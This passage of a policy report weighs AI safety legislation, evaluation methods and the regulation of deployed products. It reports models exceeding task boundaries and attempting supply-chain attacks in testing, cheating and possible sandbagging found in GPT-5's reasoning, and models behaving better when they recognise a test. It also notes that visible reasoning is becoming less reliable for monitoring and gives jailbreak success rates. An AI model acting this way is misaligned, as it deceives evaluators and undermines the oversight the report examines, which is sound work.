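Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that whistleblowers get no channel for reporting violations. The LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the public register of developers but notes that the government would see much more than it could act on.

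### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both bills put the Commerce Department in charge and use California's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but they differ in how much power they give the department.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate models? | Organisations with a Commerce licence | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
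| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | The federal district court in Washington, if Commerce asks it to |
| What must the government show? | A preliminary case at first, then a written finding | A case that persuades a judge who owes Commerce no deference |
| Can Commerce update the standards? | Yes, by regulation | No |
| What happens to state law? | It loses force on transparency, audits and incident reporting by developers | The same, and states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

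In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

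Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court procedure in a long statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that a court could act quickly, as it can when a workplace is urgently dangerous. The events of June support his concern about abuse, since Anthropic lost the use of its best public model on evidence that the government did not publish.

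Critics worry more about delay. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft has the judge consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be permanent. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this, with a time limit on the first order. Its process is slow for a wrongly accused company, but a judge without technical staff might struggle to assess a new model in a few days.

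The draft also seems weaker than what Amodei proposed in June. Axios reported that he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release when third-party assessments showed unacceptable risks. Under the leaked text, the court would not have to defer to those assessments either. Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's proposals but did not include everything the company wanted.

The draft's effect on other federal powers is also unclear. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, no other department or agency could suspend a model. Cimino, however, insisted that the draft would not replace export controls or national security powers. The FRONTIER Act is similarly ambiguous. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because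 of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, might still be able to use export controls.

Both bills would override much of existing state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the FRONTIER Act, and states could regulate deployers and protect children. The bill's supporters want uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", in the words of a co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill has no expiry date.

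Overriding state law is a greater loss if the federal rules cannot improve. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Massachusetts lawmakers have considered requiring independent evaluations every four months. The FRONTIER Act would probably prevent such a law, but Commerce could tighten its own requirements for frameworks and evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, therefore argues that a law overriding state safety rules must at least be able to evolve.

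Anthropic has promised to change its bill, calling the wording on state law "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said that states should keep an important role in standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut a model down. Cimino added that some members of Congress would not support a law that put no limits on regulation, so a bill without any override of state law might fail.

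### Why open weights raise the stakes

A 30-day review before release would delay a harmless model equally whether it is hosted or open-weight, but a review that finds a dangerous ability would prevent much more harm if the model is open-weight. If researchers instead discovered the ability ten days after release, the developer could withdraw a hosted model that day, limiting attackers to ten days of use. Attackers who had downloaded open weights would still have their copies.

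Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing hosted model counts as a substantial modification, so the developer would need a new transparency report but could publish it at the same time as the weights. Commerce could order another assessment of a very large developer after such a change, but thousands of people might have downloaded the model by then.

An emergency order would also come too late to recall the copies. It would cover modified versions and models later trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

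One response would be to require a standstill period only for open-weight releases. The developer would send its evidence to the authority 30 days before release and could publish the weights if the authority did not object. Hosted models could continue under disclosure rules. During the wait, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service and learn from how people used it, although use of a hosted model with filters would not show what people could do after removing them.

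Delaying release would postpone the benefits of open weights, which let researchers examine a model directly and let companies run it on their own computers and depend less on a few large suppliers. A model weaker than those already available for download adds little danger, so a delay makes most sense for one that would clearly extend what anyone can do without supervision.

A compute threshold may not identify that model. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the compute at the American threshold, so neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report on a model of that size. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can regulate domestic use of AI much more easily than development at the global frontier. An American standstill could delay an American open-weight model, but it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable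 one.

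## What tests at a checkpoint can show

An authority that can hold back a model needs evidence of how dangerous the model is. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Recent models have also improved faster than testers could build harder tests.

### Four kinds of evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they need good tools, plenty of computing time and a version without the usual refusals and filters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether OpenAI's model could break into real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none of the hardest group, called "Elite". The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% on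 the first three groups. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which may be partly chance but also suggests that people are poor judges of what is difficult for an AI system.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold when someone tries to get around them. Testers can work through the same interface as customers, using "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, although the developer may notice and close their accounts.

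Tendency tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it cheats or goes beyond its task. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as good at respecting task boundaries, but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers found it exceeding them. These tests need to use the instructions, tools and permissions the model will have in practice, because the set-up can greatly change a model's behaviour, as it did in ExploitGym.

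A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The simplest argument is that the model is not capable of causing serious harm. OpenAI could no longer make this argument about cyberattacks when it was preparing GPT-6 Astra. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest danger level, which includes models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A safety case for such a model has to show that the safeguards work, which is harder because someone may always find a new way around them.

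| Evidence | Access the assessor needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model with safeguards off, plus tools and a large computing budget | Refusals make the model look less capable than it is |
| Safeguard tests | The product as customers will get it, and permission to attack it | The developer may block the testers' accounts before they finish |
| Tendency tests | The set-up the model will really run in, and its visible reasoning | Testers cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate choice |
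| Safety case | The documents, the raw results and the staff who produced them | The assessor sees only the results that the developer selected |

Testers need the weights of an open-weight model so that they can retrain it to stop refusing requests before they judge what it can do.

### A simulated network with no planted way in

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a capability result from testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over an easier network, The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

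The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network has stronger security and no deliberate way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network has separate account systems for the company's offices, management and research. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details. Its only goal was to gain control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

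| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

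Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network's router was also misconfigured, so a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold gained by an earlier attacker.

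Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz reports that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. AISI therefore describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. The network's small size could have made the test harder or easier, since a small network has fewer weaknesses but also less to search.

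The test supports the conclusion that both Astra models can find and carry out a new attack on a well-secured but unmonitored network if they start with some inside access. AISI considers this consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The test does not show that a customer could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because OpenAI released that version with tighter safeguards and a real company may have people who notice the attack.

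### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n

When n is large, a model with a failure rate of about 3/n has a 5% chance of passing n independent trials without a failure. A higher rate would make that result less likely, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This limit is 3% after 100 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

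Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At that failure rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day. Testers can automate 300,000 short questions, but 300,000 runs as long and expensive as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost about $50 million and take more than 500 years of total running time, which testers could divide among copies running in parallel.

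Success in a few trials is much more informative. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs less than 5% of the time. For 11 out of 11 runs, the threshold is 76%. AISI's results therefore show that both Astra models are reliable on this network, but not that either is more reliable than the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. If it also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have a 99% chance of getting in at least once. Thesis9 adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

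Small samples also make it hard to compare versions of a model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones, from three in ten attempts to six. But if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version's success on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, is better evidence of improvement because no model had solved that simulation before.

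These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less information than a thousand different questions, and attackers look for the cases that testers missed. A clean result therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations like those tested.

### Why a dangerous model can look safe

A model's score depends partly on the software that connects it to its tools and manages its work. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, measured how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks in a live environment. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models, scoring 13 to Claude Mythos's 80. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that adding an inexpensive program to Sonnet 5 undermined the ranking. A checkpoint that cleared Sonnet 5 on its original score would have missed what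 a customer could do with that program. Testers can reduce this problem by testing several set-ups, but someone may still build a better one after release.

Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave better or deliberately perform worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of trials, a tenth of the real rate. Running more trials would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Anthropic's December audits of its own models may have had this weakness.

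One way to check is to read what a model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before its release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading also increased METR's confidence in them. The review depends on the model's honesty, and the checklist depends on the company's. AISI reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them.

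Testers also often have little time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17. Four days was enough because the model succeeded quickly and AISI could run copies in parallel. If a typical run took as long as GPT-6 Astra's, testers could fit in only two consecutive rounds. They would have little chance to study the failures, improve the tools and try again. A 30-day standstill period would allow about sixteen rounds.

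### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, so even a much better successor cannot score higher. AISI spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. Harder tests still exist, including Irregular's "Elite" challenges.

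METR's main measure is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. In March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this wide range to a test in which models could already complete nearly all the tasks.

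METR then added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a test that includes tasks of up to 270 hours would be useful for only about a year. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks of 270 hours would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Testers therefore have to estimate how long people would take. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates.

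Estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the horizon more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. An authority could use the trend to plan when it will need harder tests, but a legal limit of 30 hours would be difficult to enforce.

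A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that took 30 minutes, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

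Work that depends on judgement is even harder to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. This matters for any checkpoint that assesses whether a model could take over AI research, because choosing a research direction takes judgement.

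*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' work, Naam calculated horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. In cybersecurity, the British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) similarly warns that a high test score does not necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real flaws.

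This criticism is strongest for everyday office work, where instructions are vague and nobody can quickly check the result. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker knows immediately whether a password works, can run a model many times and needs only one success. An authority concerned about cyberattacks should therefore give more weight to a model's best results than to its average performance at work.

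Forecasts of cyber ability have also been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The newer rate implies a nearly sixfold increase over a year, rather than a nearly threefold one. An authority that used the November estimate to schedule its next test would have tested too late.

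### What a pass or a fail supports

A model passes a test for danger if testers do not find the problem they were looking for, so a fail usually supports a firmer conclusion than a pass.

| Evidence | What a fail supports | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can do the dangerous task, at least under the test's conditions | The testers could not get it to do the task with the tools, time and money they had |
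| Safeguard tests | At least one way around the protections exists | The attacks that the testers tried rarely work |
| Tendency tests | The model misbehaves in some situations | Misbehaviour is probably rare in similar situations, if the model did not recognise the test |
| Safety case | The argument has a gap, although the model may still be safe | The model is safe enough if the evidence and assumptions are correct |

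A fail can be a false alarm. A tester may mistake a harmless answer for dangerous advice, or a model may do well on a biology exam without being able to help anyone in a laboratory. Any given result should also worry an authority less if dangerous models are rare.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
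|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, are dangerous. Of the 865 that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%. An authority that banned every flagged model would ban 95 that are not dangerous, but if it ignored the test, it would release all 50 dangerous models instead of 10.

A second test can help sort the flagged models. If it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models again and nine or ten of the 95 harmless ones. About 77% of the models flagged twice will then be dangerous. But two tests that use the same prompts and tools tend to make the same mistakes, so agencies that combine their tests gain most when their methods differ.

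An authority also has to decide how much risk justifies a delay. A simple rule is to hold a release when:

P × H > C

The authority should hold a model if the expected harm avoided is greater than the cost of the delay, including the benefits that users lose while they wait. The expected harm avoided is the probability that the model is dangerous multiplied by the harm that holding it would avoid if it is. Suppose a 30-day delay costs $100 million and would avoid $1 billion of damage from a dangerous model. If a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm avoided is about $300 million, so the authority should hold it. If a model that passed has about a 1.2% chance, the expected harm avoided is about $12 million, so the authority should let it proceed.

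Whether a model is hosted or released with open weights can change the decision. If the flagged model were hosted and the developer could withdraw it after $100 million of damage, a delay would prevent at most $30 million of expected damage. It would then be better to release the model and monitor it closely. If the weights were open, the developer could not withdraw the model, so the calculation would still use the full $1 billion of damage.

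The least certain number in this calculation is the share of models that are dangerous, because nobody has a reliable estimate of it for frontier models. If it were 1% instead of 5%, only about 7% of flagged models would be dangerous, and the rule would favour releasing the open-weight model too. If it were 20%, about two-thirds of flagged models would be dangerous, and the case for holding the open-weight model back would be very strong. The rule also treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equivalent to a certain but modest loss, which many people would reject when lives are at stake. And a delay avoids harm only if someone uses the time, for example to run a second test, strengthen the safeguards or warn the people whose systems the model could be used to attack.

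## Checkpoints when a model is built into a product or service

A model that passes its developer's tests can still become part of an unsafe product. The deployer that builds the product gives the model instructions, data and tools, any of which can change its behavior. Medical and banking regulators therefore look mainly at the finished product, or at how a firm uses it.

### What the deployer adds

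Instructions set the model's role and limits and affect its safety, as OpenAI's repeat of the ExploitGym test showed. The deployer's data, such as patient records or a bank's lending rules, gives the model facts it never saw in training, along with any errors the data contains. Tools let the model act, for example by placing an order or sending a payment, so its mistakes can result in wrong orders or payments.

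A deployer can also train the model further on its own examples, which may change more of the model's behaviour than the deployer intends. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites experiments in which training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour made it misbehave much more broadly.

A check on the base model is still useful because the model's weaknesses can spread to every product that uses it. For example, the developer's tests might reveal that a model invents drug names, but they cannot detect whether one clinic's software sends the model the wrong patient's record.

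### Who is responsible for what

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", the company that sells a finished AI system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. If a software company builds an assistant on someone else's model and sells it to a hospital, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The usual sense of "deployer" is broader and includes the software company.

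For high-risk uses, a hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it or uses it for a new high-risk purpose, it takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then give the hospital the technical information it needs.

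To test a product properly, its maker needs to know which version of the model it is using, what the developer tested, where the model is known to fail and when it will change. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. In the United States, the FDA is considering a voluntary alternative for medical devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a developer would file details of its model's design, training data and failures in healthcare, along with promises to announce updates. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. The agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part.

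Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospitals and doctors are also lobbying the FDA to keep responsibility with the companies that make these products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for faults in the product itself but weaker for faults in a hospital's own records or settings, which the maker may never see.

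### When medical software counts as a device

The FDA regulates medical devices, not language models, so its role depends on what the software is for. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, Congress exempted some software from the definition of a device in 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
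2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives support or recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The third condition excludes software that advises patients directly, so the same model could be exempt when it makes suggestions to a doctor but part of a device when it makes them to a patient. The fourth condition is difficult for a language model to meet because the explanation it writes may not be the real reason for its answer.

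The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now plans to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington welcomes a new example involving a tool that writes clinical notes but finds it unclear how the FDA views the full range of such tools.

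Software that counts as a medical device usually needs FDA authorisation before sale, unless its risk is low. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most do not use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. One exception is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, its language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

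In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess products that give the model more freedom. The agency would rate each function on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Recommending a cream for poison ivy would rank low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

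The maker would then test the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone", on up to ten kinds of skill. These include recognising emergencies, calculating doses and resisting attempts to manipulate it. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure. For riskier products, the maker would add evidence from more realistic settings, starting with past patient cases. The maker could then run the product in a working hospital with its answers hidden from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The last step, if necessary, would be a clinical trial.

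The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this because a study before launch covers only one version of the product and one group of patients. If a serious error occurred once in 10,000 uses, a study of 3,000 patients would miss it about 74% of the time. Monitoring 100,000 uses would probably reveal about ten errors, but each would already have affected a patient. Accepting more uncertainty before sale therefore makes more sense where staff can correct a mistake than where a single mistake can kill.

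Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that it may need new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance and changes no rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that by November the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

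### Getting updates authorised in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. To get some of these changes authorised in advance, the maker submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data and tests for each change, the results it must achieve and how the maker will introduce it.
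- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency and wants to retrain it every three months. Its plan for these updates might require each new version to recognise all of 300 recent urgent messages. If a version passes, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar messages, and can install it without applying to the regulator again. If it misses any, the company keeps the old version. But if the company also wants the tool to recommend treatments, it needs a new review, because the plan cannot cover a new purpose.

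Changes are harder for the maker to plan for when the tool runs on a hosted model, because the model's developer may update the model without asking. Innolitics recommends contracts that fix the version and require notice of changes, and has also proposed repeating the tests every night to detect unannounced changes. But the developer will eventually retire the fixed version. The maker then has to move to a new model on the developer's timetable, whether or not the maker's plan covers such a large change.

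### Validating models in banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan or which payments look fraudulent. Before relying on a model, a bank normally validates it by having qualified and sufficiently independent people check that it works for its purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators in April, describes this work as examining the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real events, and continuing to monitor it as conditions change.

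Suppose a bank's model predicts that 400 of 10,000 borrowers will default, but 600 do. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 40, so the bank should suspect the model or a change in the economy. A language model that answers customers' questions is harder to validate because it produces no single number to compare with events, and two good answers may share hardly any words.

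Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it, but may use it sooner if the business need is urgent. In that case, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It should also validate models it buys, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret.

However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It is also not binding, so supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

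On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. It covers ordinary AI, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may assess each use before it begins and again after a major change. The bank might also record what the system can do, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. These are suggestions, and the framework creates no enforceable standards.

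State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. None of this guidance requires a bank to wait for approval before it uses a language model, so an examiner may not see the bank's tests until after customers have used the product.

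### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act will require systems that it classes as high-risk to pass a conformity assessment before sale or first use. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods.

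The duties were set to start in August 2026 for the first group of systems, but the EU postponed them that year through amendments known as the digital omnibus.

| Type of system | Original date | New date | Who normally carries out the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | The provider |
| AI in products that need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | An independent "notified body" |

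Some biometric systems are the main exception in the first group, because they may also need assessment by a notified body. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can assess the system itself, while a maker of diagnostic software usually needs a notified body's approval. Self-assessment is quicker, but nobody outside the company has to read the evidence unless an authority asks for it.

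A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A provider can avoid this by describing the change in advance and including it in the first assessment, as in the FDA's change control plans. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch systems early and then change them as little as possible.

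### Agents and their independence

Agents are harder to assess because the same model can draft an email for a person to check or run a purchasing department alone. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring an agent's degree of agency, separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent sticks to its own preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
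- Goal persistence is how hard it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Researchers would measure each part from the numbers inside the model as it works, by training a simple detector, called a linear probe, to recognise the associated pattern. A controller could then add to or subtract from that pattern until the detector's reading reached a chosen level between −1 and 1.

Regulators could require tests at standard levels, set lower limits in sensitive fields and ban any agent that scores above an overall ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. An agent in critical infrastructure might have little independence but high persistence, so that it finishes its work reliably.

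Boddy and Joseph have not shown that the controls work, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing across different agents and fields. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a hosted model does not have. An agent with a low score would not necessarily be safe, since an obedient agent can still send a large payment to the wrong account.

OCC (2026) instead bases risk on the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives the agent and the amount of human oversight. Under this approach, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can check an agent's permissions today without seeing inside the model. But this check does not show how the agent will behave within those permissions, so a reliable measure of agency would still add useful information.

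Human approval of each action is the most obvious safeguard, but it may not work on a large scale. If a hospital's agent proposes 600 actions a day and a nurse needs two minutes to check each, the checks take 20 hours. The hospital then has to hire more reviewers, let the nurse rush, or require approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

### One model, many tasks

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and monitoring each task separately can miss a fault they share. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose grouping tasks by the ability they depend on, such as summarising or translating. In their hypothetical example, a model summarises hospital stays, writes notes from consultations and prepares discharge instructions. It occasionally leaves out information in all three, but the pattern becomes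 clear only when the hospital combines the reports. Very long inputs cause the omissions, and shortening the inputs fixes all three tasks.

Suppose each of three tasks produces 1,000 summaries a week, and 1% normally leave something out. If one task has 16 omissions instead of the expected 10, a result at least that bad would happen by chance about one week in 20. If all three have 16, the total is 48 instead of the expected 30, and a total at least that high would happen by chance about one week in 700.

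Combining results can also hide a fault in a single task. If discharge instructions have 20 omissions and the other two tasks have 10 each, the total of 40 is no more unusual than 16 in one task. The 20 omissions on their own would be a much clearer warning, with a probability of about one in 300. A hospital therefore needs to check both the combined results and those for each task, and Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

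### A hospital assistant

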